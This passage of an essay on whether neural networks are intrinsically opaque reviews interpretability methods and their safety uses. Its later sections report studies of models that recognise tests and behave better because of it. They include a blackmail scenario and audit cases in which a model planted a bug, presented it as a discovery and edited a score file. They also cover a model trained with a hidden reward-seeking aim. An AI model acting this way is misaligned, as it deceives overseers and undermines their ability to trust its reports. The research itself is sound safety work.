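Parameter components are therefore probably closer to unique than SAE latents, but this does not show that they are unique. Step 4 of the argument for opacity does not depend on uniqueness, because a method can recover readable parts even if another split of the weights would be equally good. In the toy networks, SPD recovered the known mechanisms almost exactly despite overlapping features.

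For language models, the evidence against step 4 is weaker, because VPD finds steps in a calculation, not features. Braun and colleagues propose connecting the two by defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, a network has a "cat or car" feature only if it has a mechanism for that combination, and people may have no name for a feature. Many of VPD's parts do respond to properties that people can name, such as linking verbs or opening brackets. But one of the parts that carry the information that "princess" is female also responds to scientific text, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to explain all 150 parts behind the word "her".

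## Networks trained to avoid superposition

Sparse dictionaries and parameter decomposition analyze networks that have already been trained. Researchers can also change the training so that there is less superposition to untangle afterwards, an approach that *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls interpretability by design. This approach bears on step 6 of the argument for intrinsic opacity, which claims that nobody can remove superposition without losing capability.

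Step 6 could mean that any capable network has to pack its features, or only that ordinary training produces packed networks because nothing prevents it. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions, so it does not favor the more readable of two networks that predict equally well. Some packing is clearly unnecessary. In experiments by Lecomte and colleagues, two features sometimes shared a neuron while thousands of other neurons were unused.

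Superposition is easy to remove if the network's capability doesn't matter. Replacing a network with a single weighted sum of its inputs would make it readable but nearly useless. An experiment therefore has to measure both the readability gained and the capability lost. "Toy Models of Superposition", for instance, reports training some of its autoencoders against deliberately harmful changes to the input. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took changes 80% as large as the inputs.

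### Softmax linear units

An early attempt on language models came from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. They replaced the threshold function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and gives the largest numbers most of the total. Take a layer of four neurons and two features of equal strength. One lies on a single neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), and the other is spread evenly, as (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature that keeps to one neuron survives, and a spread-out one shrinks to a quarter of its strength.

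Neurons seemed much easier to interpret with this change, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more. The researchers then added a LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size, directly after the SoLU. With it, models of every size up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at 600 neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the interpretable share rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

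The LayerNorm probably made superposition possible again. When no neuron is strongly active, it scales the whole vector up, so a feature spread across many neurons regains the strength it lost in SoLU. One of the researchers, working informally and without blinding, sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to read while hiding others in small activations, which someone looking only at the SoLU outputs would miss.

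They later lost confidence in their measure too, since a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is not. But it remains true that performance fell when the design discouraged spread-out features and recovered when those features could return. This fits step 6, though the loss was limited. If a model performs like one 30–50% smaller, a developer could in principle make up the difference by training one about 1.4 to 2 times as large. However, the loss grew with model size.

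### Why idle neurons are expensive

A network with a neuron for every feature would not have to pack anything. Networks stay smaller than that because of how computers multiply.

A layer with 16,384 neurons that reads a stream of 4,096 entries does about 67 million multiplications per token. Each neuron requires the same number of multiplications whether it is active on every token or on one in 10,000. Giving each of a million features its own neuron would take about 4.1 billion multiplications per token, 61 times as many, and nearly all of them would be for inactive neurons. When features share neurons, less of the computation goes to inactive neurons.

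AI chips are bad at skipping multiplications by zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) explain that a graphics processor is fast because it moves whole blocks of numbers from memory and multiplies them together. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion in every other way. If most weights are zero and the rest are scattered, the chip either moves blocks made up mostly of zeros or uses the slower method. A chip built for scattered weights would need extra wiring to bring each one to the right place, so the OpenAI researchers think such networks can never be as efficient as dense ones.

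The computing budget limits a network's width. The most capable network for a given budget probably uses superposition, but a different way of skipping idle neurons could change that.

### More neurons, same number of weights

If a network's resource use depended only on its number of non-zero weights, it could have more neurons without using more resources, as long as each neuron had fewer connections. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether having more neurons with fewer connections each reduces interference. They trained a small network almost to convergence, then split each neuron into two or four parts and divided its inputs among them without overlap. They then removed the smallest weights until the number of non-zero weights matched the original network's, and continued training.

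One task was to decide whether any of eight groups of four on/off inputs was completely on. Researchers know that the features in this task are the eight groups. The original network, with eight neurons, was right 78.7% of the time. Splitting every neuron in two raised its accuracy to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together, and to 88.7% when the researchers divided the inputs at random.

Random splitting helps because two features interfere in a neuron only if that neuron receives the inputs of both. After a random split in two, a given half keeps each input with a probability of one half, so it keeps all eight inputs of two groups with a probability of 1/256. The split also doubles the number of neurons, so collisions become 128 times rarer. A single group is far more likely to keep all its inputs together in some neuron, because it has only four.

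Accuracy also rose on image classification, most of all for the narrowest networks. A network split from 32 original neurons matched an ordinary one with 1.2 times as many weights. Splitting by estimated features did no better than splitting at random, which suggests that the researchers had not identified the real features. In these experiments less packing brought more capability, the opposite of step 6, but only when networks are compared by their number of non-zero weights. On hardware that also multiplies the zeros, a network twice as wide needs about twice as much computation. Kong and colleagues did not test transformers, and they measured overlap between weights, not whether people could understand the resulting networks.

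### Transformers with almost no connections

The OpenAI researchers went much further with transformers trained on Python code. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, but less strictly, allowing one in four to be nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a feature over many places. Sparse weights also set the individual entries of the residual stream apart from other directions in the space, unlike in ordinary models, because rotating the space would fill in the zeros.

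To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could do it while holding everything else at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

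The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double quotes and negatively for single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's activation to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the preceding text, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment before the list would make the average too high, and that a very long list would make it too low. Both kinds of input caused errors in the full model. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, so studying the readable model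 had revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one by one, unlike in dense models. The comparison included two small models trained on simple stories, one sparse and one dense, and Pythia-70M.

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because training calculates a possible change for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both the circuits and the predictions. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions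 of non-zero weights without losing readability, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way.

Some superposition remained in circuits for harder tasks, where some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be advantageous for any network, or that their models were still too narrow, with thousands of entries where an SAE may have millions.

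They also tried to avoid the inefficiency of running a sparse model by training one alongside an existing dense model, with small translators between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type value from double to single and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If this worked at scale, people could study the readable model and use the efficient one, but they would depend on the translation being accurate.

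### Do mixture-of-experts models pack less?

Mixture-of-experts layers are already a widely used way to skip idle neurons. Each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The chip multiplies the chosen experts as dense blocks, as usual, and skips the rest. Extra neurons then take up memory but add little computation, so there should be less pressure for features to share neurons. Since 2022, several researchers have predicted that these models would need less superposition.

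Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by dividing the toy autoencoder into experts. A dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions stored more features than it had dimensions, while versions with the same dimensions divided among 4, 10 or 20 experts stayed close to one feature per dimension. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other. But the dense network reconstructed its inputs better, with a loss about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, and this gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The comparison puts the divided versions at a disadvantage, because all versions had the same total size but only a fifth to a quarter of the experts were active on any input. The prediction is about models that use the saved computation to add neurons.

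Full-sized models give a more relevant test. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) examined 12 language models with sparse probes, which try to detect a property from a few neurons. Across 58 properties, such as parts of speech and code elements, the best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model was consistently better than the best one in a dense model, and often nearly as good as a larger group of neurons. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, beat a dense seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. Neurons were also cleaner in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts at a time, than in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

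These probes received only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The filtering could also raise the scores by itself. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the property, a detector that always outputs yes has an F1 score of 0.95. The result therefore supports the prediction but doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons. Experts also write their results to the same residual stream as the rest of the model, so adding experts doesn't reduce superposition there.

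Herbst and colleagues then interpreted whole experts. They had a language model label hundreds of them and found that many have a narrow task, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Mixture-of-experts designs have become the dominant way to scale language models because they give more capability for the same computation. If their neurons really are cleaner, developers made these models more readable without trying to.

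### A limit or a price

If making a network readable always reduced its capability, developers with a fixed budget would get the best performance from packed networks, and the most capable model at any time would be one that people can't read directly. Opacity would then be intrinsic to leading systems in a practical sense. It would not be intrinsic in the strict sense, because a developer could build a readable network with the same abilities later or at greater expense, so Step 6 would describe a delay.

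The length of the delay depends on whether the performance penalty grows with capability, and the experimental results conflict. The penalty for SoLU without LayerNorm grew with model size, and the readability gain from SoLU with LayerNorm shrank at 64 layers. Widening weight-sparse models improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but only in models far smaller than commercial ones. In models that people already use, sparser routing was associated with cleaner neurons. None of these designs removed superposition from a capable language model, so nobody has measured the full loss in performance.

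If networks can avoid superposition with a practical amount of extra compute, either now or with better chips and training methods, then superposition is a design choice. I think the evidence so far favors this view, although weight-sparse training currently takes too much compute to be practical.

Networks trained to avoid superposition might still be hard to understand. Gao and colleagues expect their method to produce enormous circuits for complex behaviour, and they acknowledge that more capable models may do some tasks in ways that no simple description can capture.

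## What the answer would mean for highly capable models

Developers already release very capable models that nobody can read in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, a gap that may widen as models grow. How much this matters depends on whether researchers end up with no readable decomposition of such models, a partial one or a nearly complete one, and on what they need it for. A developer can notice that a model is representing blackmail by finding one concept, but showing that a model contains no plan to deceive anyone requires a complete list of what the model represents.

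### Finding one concept and ruling one out

A detector for a known concept, called a probe, needs a single direction in activation space, such as the difference between the average activation vectors with and without the concept. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a probe consists of 4,096 numbers and a threshold, however many other features share the layer. Those features don't have to be untangled, as long as they interfere little with this one concept. As an example relevant to safety, Templeton and colleagues mention that simple probes predicted harmful behaviour in a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to behave well until a trigger appears.

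Shi and colleagues put a successful probe near the lower end of their scale of evidence, since the model may not use what the probe finds. Such modest evidence can be enough for a monitor, but false alarms must be rare. If one conversation in a million involves planned sabotage and a probe wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

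Dictionaries are more useful for concepts that nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, it replied that it had, although a transformer can't forget a word on request. Just before the reply, a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active. When they set that latent to twice its highest normal value, the model gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. The researchers say they might not have predicted that this latent would be involved. They also built directions by subtraction, using the same few examples that had led them to latents. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as expected. The directions might have done better with more examples, as simple directions did in the later comparisons on 500 concepts.

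Ruling out a concept is much harder. Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in 2022 that if people could list all of a model's features, they could make claims about the whole model, for instance that it has no feature of a certain kind. Researchers call this enumerative safety. They also pointed out a problem with the simplest version. A model that can write crime novels or spot fraud has to represent deception, so a deception feature is not a sign of danger. The useful claim would be that such features play no part in, say, the model's reports about its own work. To support that claim, people would have to read the model's computation as well as its features, which means overcoming step 5 of the argument for opacity as well as step 4.

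### Rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete their dictionaries were by checking whether particular concepts had latents. They gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five latents most active on the phrase's last token. A language model described these latents, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough and dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary.

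"Scaling Monosemanticity" examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. The more often a word occurred in text like the SAE's training data, the more likely it was to have a latent. The chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million words. The same rule held for the two smaller dictionaries. If it continues to hold, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents to have a 50% chance of a latent.

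For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a billion latents would have about eight trillion weights, because each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 4,096 weights each. It would also need far more data than the 40 billion tokens OpenAI used for its GPT-4 dictionary, which would contain a concept that appears once per billion tokens only about 40 times. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They estimated that finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model itself, and concluded that the field needs more efficient algorithms.

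The rule is somewhat uncertain because counting a word such as "lead" also counts its other meanings. The SAE's training text also closely resembled the model's, so it is unclear whether a concept's frequency in one or the other matters. A model can represent a concept that has no latent of its own, for example by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state" to represent New York City. This helps anyone trying to read the model, since the parts may already have labels, but someone searching a list of latents for one dangerous entry could miss a dangerous idea that exists only as a combination of harmless ones.

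Failing to find a feature is weak evidence that a model lacks it unless the search would find nearly all such features. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a separate feature for some dangerous concept, then finds no latent for it. If such a feature has a 50% chance of getting a latent, the probability that the model has it falls to 33%. If the chance is 5%, the probability falls only to 49%. To bring it down to 1%, the dictionary would have to include 99% of such features. Rarer concepts are less likely to get a latent, and concepts that matter for safety may well be rare in ordinary text. A more capable model probably also knows more rare concepts.

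Even an infinitely large SAE might also leave a residual unexplained, and any feature in that residual would be missing from the list.

### If no readable decomposition exists

If steps 4 and 5 turn out to be true of leading models, people could still probe for concepts they can name, restrict what a model has access to, and require human approval for risky actions. For everything else, developers would have to judge a model by its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says the usual methods, training on human feedback and trying to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training or tests in order to pass them.

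Models already notice some tests. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, used a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test. Nobody could tell from its behaviour alone how much of the good behaviour depended on its belief that it was being tested.

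### If people can read part of a model

The same study shows what a partial decomposition can add. The researchers built what they call the Jacobian lens. It gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction in the activation space of a middle layer. To find the direction for "spider", they measured how a small change in the activation vector alters the model's tendency to say "spider", now or later in the text, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. If a small push raised the score by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, the average of the two would be 2. Averaging removes effects that belong to only one context. As a formula, the score of word w is

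u_w · (J h),

where h is the activation vector, J the average table of how the final layer responds to small changes in h, and u_w the direction that the model itself uses to score the word at the end.

Unlike an SAE's latents, these directions already have names, and finding them doesn't require training a dictionary. The directions overlap because there are more words than dimensions. Typically about 25 of them are active at once. The researchers call the sums of a few such directions the J-space.

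The researchers then measured how much of a concept lies in the J-space. For each of many concepts, they recorded the activation vector before the model answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 others. Only 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance lay in the J-space. In one experiment, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers swapped the item for another by changing only the activation vector, and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely answers.

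| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The word directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

When they held the relevant word directions at their original values, the small effect of the remainder disappeared. However, the comparison scales every change to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it almost four times as strong relative to the remainder. The table therefore does not measure how much each part contributes at its natural size.

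The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears among the highest-scoring words in its middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 90 questions of this kind, swapping only the J-space part of the unstated step produced the matching new answer 61% of the time, while swapping only the rest of that step did so 28% of the time.

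Much of what a language model does does not depend on these word directions. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it said the passage was in French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. Removing the ten strongest word directions at every token left sentiment judgements and multiple-choice answers almost unchanged, but the strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Anthropic says the edited model still interacts normally but has lost its higher-order functions.

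The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activation vectors beyond what random directions would explain, so even a small residual could contain something as important as the J-space.

### Reading silent assessments in audits

In the blackmail test, words such as "leverage" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared early on. Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional". The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. The model therefore behaved well partly because it knew it was in a test. People could not have learned this from the unedited runs alone.

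They also applied the lens to transcripts from the alignment audit that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's code, inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The readout included "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug, before its own text contained any such word. In another, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and edited the file containing the score. The readout included "manipulation" as it did so. The researchers also applied the lens to a case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. The model had ignored made-up search results, and the readout included "fake" and "injection", so it had apparently recognised an attempt to manipulate it.

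These transcripts show that the readout can reveal something the output does not, but they were hand-picked, and the misconduct in the Opus 4.6 cases was already known. Models with a planted fault are a fairer test. One such model had learned to seek high scores from the flawed scoring systems used in its training and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words at the start of its replies, even to unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim. A simpler lens, which skips the averaging step, found neither word. Someone who did not know the planted aim would still have had to notice these two words among many ordinary ones.

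Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues do not claim that all misaligned reasoning passes through the J-space. Routine computations can bypass it, so a well-practised form of misconduct might too. The lens only has directions for concepts that the model's vocabulary expresses in a single token, and some of its readouts make no sense to anyone. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a language model's account of how it adds two numbers has little to do with how it actually adds them. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit.

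A partial decomposition could support claims of absence if people could prove that the rest of the network has little effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes borrowing such proofs from physics. Physicists can predict how a material behaves without following every particle, because a set of methods called renormalisation lets them show which small-scale details stop mattering at larger scales. A similar result for a network might show that everything outside the readable part can change the score for a harmful action by at most 0.5. If the score was 3 below the point at which the model would act, the developer could ignore the rest. The paper offers this as a research programme, and nobody has such a bound for a language model. The search for damaging removals in the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues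 split into components showed that many small effects can add up to a large one.

### If a nearly complete decomposition exists

A nearly complete list of features would make searching for dangerous ones far more informative. But the list could have 100 million entries, so people would look them up one at a time, and would understand the model only in the sense that they could answer particular questions about it. Templeton and colleagues call the number of features and circuits a challenge in itself, and hope that larger-scale structure will make it manageable. The number of entries doesn't show that understanding is impossible, because an organisation can divide the work among its members, as happens with operating systems.

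A list of active features also leaves out how they fit together. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" might activate the same features for dog, man and biting. Gurnee, Lindsey and colleagues raise this problem for their own lens, since a readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates the three. A better test of understanding is whether people can use the features to predict what the model will do in new situations. The OpenAI researchers passed a small version of this test when they used their account of a bracket-closing circuit to predict errors that the full model then made.

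Some entries might stand for things that no person has a concept of. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that distinguished its chosen lines of play from worse ones. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn the concept from example positions and if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

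So people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar concept from examples, without a word for it, which makes the concept opaque only relative to what they knew before. But four players are a small sample, and they were among the best in the world. The method also excluded concepts that the weaker network could not learn, so the study can't show how many concepts human students would fail to learn. And because chess positions have checkable answers, people would find it harder to confirm that they had grasped an unfamiliar concept that a model used in planning or politics.

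### What researchers expect

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that the field is pursuing the wrong goal. A large model can take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone can compress one into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty. Size is a strong argument against a complete explanation of a model. At half a megabyte per novel, one terabyte is the length of two million novels, though much of what a model stores may be irrelevant to any one question. Size is a weak argument against detectors, which need only one direction each, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal relies on such directions.

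Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reached a similar practical conclusion in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that current methods can't give high confidence that a model is safe, partly because researchers can't tell what their tools have missed. He still values them as one safeguard among several. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering. It would choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on tasks with clear results, and try simple methods first. Nanda's commentary for the 2026 Anthropic study includes an independent replication of some of its findings on an open-weight model. The lens suits his team's approach because it takes little compute and isn't meant to list every feature.

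Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, and set his company the target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He urged haste because very powerful AI might arrive before people could examine it, and he considered it unacceptable to deploy such systems while knowing nothing about how they work. He cited an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools. The audit cases from 2026 are further successes of this kind, but they don't show what share of problems the tools would find, which his target depends on.

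In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Lee Sharkey and his co-authors treat the failures of current tools as problems to solve. Shi and colleagues describe the paper as covering the field's methods, their use for particular goals, and related social and technical questions. The problems with methods include the limits of sparse dictionary learning. Sharkey has since co-authored papers on one alternative, which splits networks into parameter components. If the difficulty lies in the dictionaries, better decompositions could still produce a nearly complete list of a model's concepts. If it lies in the number of things a capable model knows, researchers would also need a way to find concepts that appear once in a billion words.
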